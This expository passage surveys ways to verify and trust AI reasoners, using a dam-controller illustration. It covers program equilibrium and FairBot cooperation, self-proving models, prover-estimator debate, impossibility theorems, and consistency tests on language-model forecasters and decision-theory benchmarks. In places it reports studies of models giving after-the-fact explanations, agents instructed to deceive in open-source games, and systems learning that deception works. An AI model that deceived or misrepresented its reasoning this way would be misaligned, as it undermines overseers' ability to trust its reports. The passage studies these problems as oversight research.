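A group at Google has proposed a basis for trust that needs no theorem about ideal agents. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask when people should trust AI systems that gather, judge and produce knowledge with little supervision. They want such a system to have three properties that others can verify:

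- *Competence.* Before wide deployment, the system should reach agreed standards in each field, in tests that experts supervise. It should also keep its knowledge up to date. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should revise what it believes about the Catholic Church's views.
- *Falsifiability.* On request, the system should explain how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold.
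- *Epistemic virtue.* The system should reliably avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge, and revise its beliefs. Only its behaviour counts here, whatever its internal states.

Marchal and colleagues add that the system's aims should fit those of the people it serves, and that this may include preserving their ability to think for themselves. They also hold that trustworthiness comes partly from institutions. Peer review and penalties for dishonesty make human experts more credible. For AI systems, they suggest secure digital credentials, signed records of where information came from, and logs of what one system asked another. When two trustworthy systems disagree, a third could examine their logs and decide between them.

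At the dam, such an audit could quickly expose the desert controller. If the controller had to report its estimated storm frequency, an engineer could compare that figure with local weather records. An honest explanation from the revenue controller would also reveal the problem. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models often give plausible explanations for answers they had already reached. They also warn that systems dealing with one another may learn that deception works, and they propose penalising a system that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another system.

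This approach replaces the theorem with a record of performance, but the engineers still need a premise much like robustness. They must assume that a system that did well in tests will also do well in conditions the tests did not include, and no theorem shows how far that assumption holds. An adjudicating system would also need to be assessed, so the circularity remains.

Marchal and colleagues also consider systems that come to know more than their assessors in critical areas. Assessors could then no longer check the answers directly, so they would have to judge the process behind them by its plausibility, testability and internal consistency. The formal theories are most precise about internal consistency, but the desert controller was perfectly consistent, and somebody had to look at the weather to catch its mistake.

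## Proving that another system meets the conditions

The engineers at the dam have the program's code, so they could try to prove that it meets a theorem's conditions instead of judging it by its record. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem limits how far they can automate such proofs.

### Rice's theorem

A behavioural property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. An example is "never orders gate 3 to open by more than two metres". Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

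If a checker could do this for the two-metre limit, it could also determine whether any given program stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P with the gate motors disconnected and then orders gate 3 to open fully. The new program breaks the limit exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist. The proof for other properties is similar, but the new program ends with a different step.

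The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for every program, but the engineers may still be able to prove something about the one program they have to assess. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any program that gets that result.

Better still, they can write the program so that the proof is easy. Suppose every order to the gates passes through a few lines of code that cap the opening at two metres. Those lines run on a separate chip that the rest of the program cannot alter or bypass. The engineers can then prove the limit from those lines alone, however complicated the rest is. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that nobody can maximise both generality and safety certification, and that only a system that is no longer general can be certified to stay safe as it modifies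 itself. That may be true if the verifier must be infallible and settle every case, but the two-metre limit holds however the rest of the program modifies itself.

The limit alone doesn't guarantee that the town stays dry, because that also depends on the river, which the code does not describe. The conditions in the theorems about ideal agents concern how a program reasons, and a chip at the output cannot enforce them. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that their algorithm is a logical inductor because they had designed it to be one. Nobody designs a trained neural network's reasoning line by line, so a similar proof about one has much less structure to start from.

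### Programs that read each other's code

In one well-studied case, a program proves something about another program and then acts on it. Suppose two programs each control a dam on the same river and must either hold back water or release it. If both hold back, each gets 2 units. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since releasing gains a program one unit whatever the other does. Suppose also that each program can read the other's source code before it chooses.

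A controller could be written to hold back if the other's code is identical to its own and release otherwise. It would then cooperate with its copies, and nobody could exploit it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of these controllers a program equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that this arrangement is fragile, because if one owner adds even a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both release.

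Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, both cooperation and defection seem possible, because each program's choice depends on what can be proved about the other's. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", and again read □ as "Peano Arithmetic proves":

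1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' code.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem kept the machine from relying on its successor's proofs, but here it shows that the FairBots cooperate, because their code is enough to prove line 3. The result depends on what each program must prove before it acts. If each defected only after proving that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

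The two FairBots can use different programming languages and even different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove the facts the argument needs. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots are also in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, an owner who replaces a FairBot with another program gets at most 2 if the new program cooperates. If the new program defects, the other FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the owner gets 1.

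Soundness matters more than consistency here. Suppose a FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent but unsound. Its opponent cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise, so it always defects. The FairBot falsely proves that this opponent will cooperate, so it holds its water back and gets nothing.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 units. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this proof, PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if Peano Arithmetic does not prove that the program cooperates,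 and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues looked for a best program of this type and found several obstacles to even defining one.

### Proofs of limited length

These programs search through all of the infinitely many possible proofs, but a real program has to stop. FairBot with budget k looks only at proofs of at most k characters. The original argument no longer applies, because a proof of cooperation might exist but be too long for the programs to find.

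Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate", and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

*Suppose S proves that, for every large enough k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k). Then S proves that p(k) holds for every k above some number.*

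For the FairBots, f(k) is k, and their code guarantees the first sentence, so they cooperate whenever their budget is large enough. The logarithm appears because writing down a number k takes about log k characters. If the general proof took 10,000 characters, for example, applying it to a budget of one million would take only slightly more, so both programs would find the resulting proof within their budgets.

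The search is still far too slow to be practical if the programs try every possible text. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and most interesting proofs are longer than that.

James Payor found a related lemma with a shorter proof than Löb's theorem:

*If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.*

1. x → (□x → x), because anything implies a true sentence.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
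3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof needs no self-referential sentence and doesn't use D3, the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable. It also extends easily to groups. Let x be "all three controllers hold back", and suppose that each controller holds back if it can prove "if it is provable that all three hold back, then they do". The assumption of the lemma then follows from their code, so all three hold back. For a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, this condition is equivalent by Löb's theorem to requiring a proof that all three hold back, though it looks weaker. These controllers are therefore as hard to exploit as FairBot.

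The lemma is attractive for agents that use probabilities, because the derivation of Löb's theorem fails for them at D3. But they don't quite satisfy D2 either. An agent that is 99% confident of φ and 99% confident of "if φ, then ψ" may be only 98% confident of ψ.

### Language models that play with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied how well language models handle such games without being given proofs. They first tested whether models can predict what a program will do from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and checked the answers by running the programs.

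To stop models from recognising strategies by name, the researchers removed the comments and the names of the programs. In a harder version, they also replaced every name in the code with random text. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time in the easier version and 84.2% in the harder one. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that make random choices were harder to classify.

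Newer models would probably score higher, but the test is easier than the controllers' problem. An unconditional cooperator and a program that copies its opponent's last move both get the label "cooperative", although only the second punishes defection. A controller has to predict how the other program will respond to the controller's code.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs then played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive whenever it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can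 take coins at each other's expense.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the other agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. Agents that only maximised their own payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

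These agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage. Afterwards they examined it much less and relied more on how the opponent had played, so they did not cooperate the way FairBot does. The experiment included no formal verification, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models can meet safety requirements that a machine can check. The results suggest that visible code can help models anticipate one another, but a model that misjudges one program in eight gives much weaker assurance than a proof.

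### Models that prove each answer

The engineers could also check each of the reasoner's answers instead of proving anything about the reasoner itself. They could do this with an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a simple verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, which it may choose at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this to trained models. Their verifier is a short program that people write for one particular task, and it must meet two conditions:

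- *Completeness.* Some honest prover can convince it of every correct answer.
- *Soundness.* For every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with a probability greater than s, however much computing power the prover has.

Soundness here is similar to soundness in proof systems, but probabilistic. It protects the user on each question, whereas a test score describes only a model's average performance. A model is β-self-proving if, on questions from a given source, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the soundness error.

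Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. If the numbers are 240 and 46, a model can prove that the answer is 2 by supplying the numbers −9 and 47. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 240 and 46 and that −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. Any common divisor of 240 and 46 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 2. No choice of numbers would let a model prove that the answer is 1 or 4. The verifier needs only a few multiplications, and it doesn't matter how the model found its answer.

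In one training method, the model imitates examples of successful exchanges with the verifier, which someone has to provide. In the other, the model generates its own exchanges with the verifier and learns from the successful ones, so it must sometimes succeed at the start. Developers have since widely adopted versions of the second method to train language models to reason.

Even with this guarantee, many accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose a model is correct on only 1% of questions and can prove all of those answers, and that s is also 1%. In the worst case, the verifier also accepts wrong answers to nearly 1% of all questions, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. The engineers can reduce s by repeating the exchange with fresh random questions, or discard a model that fails so often.

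The main difficulty is building the verifier, because someone must define the task exactly, write a verifier for it and prove the verifier sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that it and similar work rely on verifiers designed by hand. At the dam, a verifier could check that a schedule of gate movements keeps the water below a certain level in a given computer model of the river, but not whether the model is accurate or a storm is coming. A person could serve as the verifier, but the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore studies reviewers who may make mistakes.

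### Debate between a prover and an estimator

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that no short program can check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and break their disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. However, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into smaller claims in such a way that nobody can find the false one. For example, it could claim that a very large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but no efficient method is known for finding which range contains a factor.

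Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability for the claim under debate.
2. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these too.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the original claim was too high or too low, and gains or loses points according to what the probabilities for the subclaims imply.
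4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats for d levels. At the last level a person judges the claim. Each level carries larger rewards than the one before.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1% probability of being false. The prover cannot then point to a probability that is far off, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

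An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so this argument is 4-stable. An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims to be true is only 10-stable, since a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

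The main theorem has two halves:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover there is an estimator, needing only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, that holds the prover's average earnings to (the proportion of its answers that are correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error η.

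A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, when each side's strategy is nearly optimal and the estimator adapts to the prover's strategy, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε can be small. This probability is an average over questions, so the engineers cannot be sure that any particular debate will end with the right answer. The second half does not need stability. If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the prover loses, which is safe but unhelpful.

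The estimator's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᵠ and to 1/η². With ten subclaims, the first factor is already about 10¹⁰. The error η must also be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is only 1/256 for a 4-stable argument with three levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant and show that their method can then take much less computation than checking a complete argument. But their proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Training has to find one another way. They also assume that the person at the end judges correctly, and leave systematic human errors to later work.

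The paper's July 2026 revision reports that an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error. The error suggests that readers of a safety proof have to check the proof as well as the system.

Debate also needs two systems of comparable ability and a reason for one of them to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover instead. It considers long calculations that consult people or a database many times, and assumes the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, for example, a sample of 60 misses all the errors less than 5% of the time. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must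 first commit to a summary of all the questions and answers, so it cannot adjust them after learning which ones the verifier will check.

Without an assumption of this kind, a single prover is not enough. If one wrong answer could change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer. So both the debate protocol and the single-prover protocol work best for conclusions that rest on a lot of independent evidence. A safety argument for a dam often depends on every part being right instead, because the town may flood if any one gate, cable or calculation fails.

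### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that no amount of ingenuity will produce a system with all three of the properties in their title. An earlier version used the words "safe" and "artificial general intelligence" for the first and last, and the definitions matter more than the names:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
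- A group of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose the engineers have an AI reviewer that reads programs and reports whether they always finish. Someone writes a program called Contrary, which submits its own code to the reviewer. If the reviewer reports that Contrary always finishes, Contrary runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once.

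1. If the reviewer answered "yes", Contrary would run forever, so the answer would be false.
2. If it answered "no", Contrary would stop, so this answer would be false too.
3. An accurate reviewer therefore answers "don't know", and Contrary stops.
4. Engineers who assume that the reviewer is accurate can follow these steps, so they can prove that Contrary always finishes. The reviewer cannot report this, so it is not a human-level reasoner.

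In this simple version the engineers don't need trust, because they could run Contrary and watch it stop. They do need it in the full proof, which also covers reviewers that may never reach an answer. There, the program takes as input another program and a supposed record of the reviewer approving it. If the record is valid, the program runs the approved one and puts "not" in front of the output. It finishes on every input only because every program the reviewer approves finishes, and nobody can confirm by running it that it always finishes. If the reviewer ever approved this program, someone could give it its own code and the record of its approval as input, and its output would have to differ from itself.

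Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to any behavioural property covered by Rice's theorem, such as never entering a harmful state, under mild conditions on the reviewer. They also prove a time-limited version. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people can show, with a short proof, will not stop within T steps, but an accurate reviewer must abstain on it if limited to slightly fewer than T steps.

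The mathematics is sound, but "human-level" is a misleading name for the third property, because a person can lack it too. If a chief engineer is accurate, she never asserts the sentence "The chief engineer will never assert this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and colleagues who trust her can prove it, but she can't assert it, so by the same standard she isn't a human-level reasoner either. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not mean to show that people are superior to AI. The argument shows that one reasoner can use the assumption that another is accurate in ways the other cannot, much as a stronger system can prove Peano Arithmetic consistent when Peano Arithmetic cannot.

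Their definition of trust is also much stricter than the ordinary one. People trust doctors and bridge inspectors without assuming that they have never made a false claim. An engineer who thinks the reviewer is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 has good reason to use it, but she cannot complete the proof about Contrary from that belief alone. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, but they require the probability for every program to be within 0.25 of the true one. A reviewer that was badly wrong about Contrary and right about a million other programs would fail this test, even though it would be well calibrated in the usual sense, which is about averages.

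In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and van der Schaar (2024) show that an AI will be wrong infinitely often, even on basic arithmetic problems, if it always answers and treats differently worded versions of a problem alike. Their result does not assume that anyone trusts the system, but they too conclude that a trustworthy system must be able to say "I don't know".

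For the engineers, that is a minor drawback in most cases. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that it may not be implausible for a program to consult a general-purpose AI about itself. At the dam, for example, a successor might ask the reviewer's opinion of its code before each gate movement, but the contradiction arises only if the successor then does the opposite of what the reviewer predicts. The engineers would have good reason not to install such a program.

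## Testing people and language models against the formal standards

Even if the engineers cannot prove much about how the program reasons, they can still test whether its answers are consistent. A program that gives a probability of 0.6 both to a storm and to no storm has made a mistake, and the engineers can detect it before they know whether a storm will come. The desert controller would pass every such test and still be badly wrong, but it was invented as an illustration. Real reasoners that are more coherent may usually be more accurate too. Researchers have looked for this link, first in people and more recently in language models.

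### Weighting people by their coherence

Several studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s found no consistent link between the coherence of people's probability judgments and their accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies had too few participants to detect one. The studies' measures also didn't match, because opposite errors cancelled out in the measure of coherence but not in the measure of accuracy. For *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022), Zhu, Newall and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which poker novices, occasional players and experts judged probabilities in poker and in an equivalent task with urns. Participants whose judgments were more coherent were also more accurate.

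In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues averaged a group's probabilities, giving more weight to people whose probabilities were more coherent, and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. The participants were 58 undergraduates, who gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was.

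Suppose a student gives "Armstrong" 0.7, "Aldrin" 0.2 and "one of the two" 0.6. The last number should be the sum of the others, since the two men can't both have been first. The nearest coherent numbers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−β × distance), where a larger β reduces the weight of incoherent answers more. With β = 10, this student's weight is about 0.18. A second student who answers 1, 0 and 1 is coherent and has a weight of 1. If we use the first student's corrected numbers, the simple average of the two students' probabilities for Armstrong is 0.8, and the weighted average is 0.94.

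Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data with a different measure of error, the average distance between a probability and the truth. Weighting by coherence reduced this error by at most 21.4% compared with a simple average. The weighting worked better when students had to judge all the other topics before returning to the next statement about the moon. People find it hard to stay coherent with an answer they gave 60 questions ago, but someone who knows that Armstrong was first doesn't need to remember earlier answers, because true answers always fit together. When the related statements come one after another, a student who knows only that the numbers should add up can look just as coherent as one who knows the history.

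The second dataset came from 2,858 people who read about an island with two species of turtle that look alike but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Some participants learned how common each species was and how often it carried each gene, and had to work out the rest. Others were given the opposite information. Here the weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. This is less surprising than the result for general knowledge, because Bayes' theorem is enough to give the right answer, so coherence and accuracy are nearly the same thing.

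Both data sets also include people who were coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to everything, which is perfectly coherent but gives no information about turtles. With strong weighting, larger groups did slightly worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of these four. A student who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong" also looks coherent. The sum of "Armstrong" and "Aldrin" is a better check, because answering 0.5 to all three statements violates it.

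A person's coherence on one topic was also a poor guide to their accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and inconsistent. The gains were more reliable in the turtle task, where every question requires the same skill. So if the engineers want to use coherence to judge a forecast of tonight's storm, they should ask related questions about that storm and scatter them among other questions.

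### Consistency checks for language model forecasters

A language model can answer each question in a separate conversation, so it has no earlier answers to remember. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this to test forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and all had known answers by late August 2024.
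2. A language model turned these into sets of related questions. One kind of set contains "Will P happen?", "If P happens, will Q?" and "Will both happen?".
3. Further calls to a language model removed sets that were badly formed or combined unrelated subjects, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
4. The forecaster gave a probability for each question separately.

Each of the ten kinds of set had its own rule. In the example, the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both P and Q.

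Paleka and colleagues score a set of answers by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The price moves as the trader buys or sells, unlike in the Dutch book argument, where prices stay fixed and a trader could repeat the same bets for unlimited profit. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false, using natural logarithms.

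Suppose a forecaster gives both "storm" and "no storm" a probability of 0.6. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. If there is a storm, the trader loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on "storm" and gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on "no storm". The profit is 0.041, and by symmetry it is the same if there is no storm. No other prices guarantee more, so the forecaster's score is 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 would score roughly 0.01.

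The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 differs from 1 by the same amount as the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair's score is about 0.057, nearly six times as high. This seems right, because giving "no storm" a probability of 1% is very different from giving it 11%.

Many of the forecasters did badly. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the check on a claim and its negation more than half the time. That result is now history. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is more likely to matter for later models. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A positive correlation in this table means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

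| Measure compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (P, Q given P, both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check (P, not P) | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is a useful comparison because stronger models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test of ability will correlate with forecasting. By the betting score, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test of general knowledge did, while the conditional check did much better than either. Scoring the ten checks by statistical error instead raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. But with few forecasters and ten checks, some high correlations could be luck, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold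 for later models.

The correlations also compare one forecaster with another, so they could help the engineers choose between two programs, but they don't show which of a program's forecasts to believe. Paleka and colleagues hope that consistency can substitute for accuracy on questions that nobody can check for years, but all the questions they tested were about events within a few months. They have published 3,000 further sets about events up to 2028 that could test this.

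### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that would earn the trader the most, and reports the one for the original question. The program can repeat this on its own output. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

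This is consistent with the result that moving to the nearest coherent probabilities always reduces inaccuracy, because that result concerns the total error over all the related questions. In the earlier example, the machine moved from 0.5 for "storm" and 0.7 for "no storm" to 0.4 and 0.6. If a storm comes, its squared error on "no storm" falls from 0.49 to 0.36, but its error on "storm" rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The total falls slightly, but anyone who asked only about "storm" gets a worse answer.

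The same problem would arise if developers trained a model to pass consistency checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of them, just as the four people in the turtle experiments did. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail. A correlation found among models not trained for consistency might disappear once developers start training for it.

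Leading models have improved a great deal on the easier tests of this kind. *LogiConBench* (2026), which proposes a harder test of whether models contradict themselves, reports that they already exceed 95% on existing ones. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called ACCoRD, which covers philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. It gives separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether the probabilities and preferences in their answers are consistent. For instance, "A and B" should never be more probable than A. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. As of August 2026, even the best models were still well below perfect consistency on this test.

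ACCoRD does not test whether the correlation with accuracy holds for newer models, because most of its questions have no agreed answers to compare with. Cooper and colleagues make the more limited claim that inconsistency on a set of questions is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default. This holds whatever the correlation is, since inconsistent answers cannot all be right. At the dam, a failed check would be a reason to investigate the program.

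### Competence and attitude in decision theory

Decision theory is harder to test than probability because experts disagree about what an agent should do. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of capability and attitude questions about problems like Newcomb's. Capability questions have a correct answer that anyone who understands the theories should reach, such as what a causal decision theorist would do in a given case. Attitude questions, such as whether to take one box, have no agreed answer, so they don't count towards the score. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the set, now called DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions.

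Cooper and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% expected from guessing. So the questions can no longer distinguish between the leading models, though they can still identify a weak one. They are also multiple-choice and describe each situation clearly, whereas a program controlling a dam would first have to notice that another program was predicting its actions.

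*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post, reports that in the 2024 study, models that did better on capability questions were more likely to take one box. (A "thirder" takes one side in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle.) The post's author put Newcomb's problem to seven models current in early 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all seven took one box. Most also said they would smoke in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking.

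The author also replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, and the results make it doubtful that the models were applying any theory. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory now all recommend taking both boxes, but only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated nearly the same values as DeepSeek and still took one box. The author regards Grok's answer as more principled, but it is unclear which principle would support it. The test was informal, with a few prompts per model, and the models may simply have repeated the most common view in their training text.

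Competence and attitude may also be harder to separate than the design of DTBench suggests. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 Newcomb-type problems. The models favoured evidential decision theory about 84% of the time. They answered 93.8% of the questions about that theory correctly, but only 48.7% of those about causal decision theory. They may have been applying evidential decision theory to some of the causal questions, or the causal questions may have been harder.

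### Training that changes a model's decision theory

A model's attitude can shift even when nobody means to change it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The training method grades each answer by how well it would do against the other answers in the same batch of 16, and reinforces the answers that score above average.

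Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are "cooperate" and 4 are "defect". Each "cooperate" answer is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and earns (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 on average. Each "defect" answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and earns 24/15 = 1.6. Training therefore favours defection until every answer is "defect" and earns 0. If all 16 had been "cooperate", each would have earned 1. Bell and colleagues found a similar result in Newcomb's problem, where a learner moved towards taking both boxes even though it earned less that way.

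The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 of its answers switched from the evidential side to the causal side, and 2 switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games exactly like this one. But companies do train models in settings with several agents, where a weaker version of the same pressure could arise. If the engineers at the dam test the program's decision theory, they should test it again after any further training.

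Kimi's answers also depended on how the question was worded, so relying on one wording would have given a misleading picture of its attitude. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in this game. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20. But it still never agreed when asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperation in this game, recommends irrational behaviour in it.

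### Preferences that grow more coherent with scale

An agent that maximises expected utility also needs coherent preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can describe it, and someone could charge it a small fee for each swap around the cycle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, independently sampled language models' preferences and tested how well a utility function fit them. They found that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

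How much this implies depends on what the stated preferences represent. A capable model can answer consistently as almost any character, so coherent answers don't establish whose values they express. If a test requires a choice between every pair of outcomes, it will also record preferences where the model has none. Kimi's answers about cooperation show how much an apparent attitude can depend on how someone asks about it.

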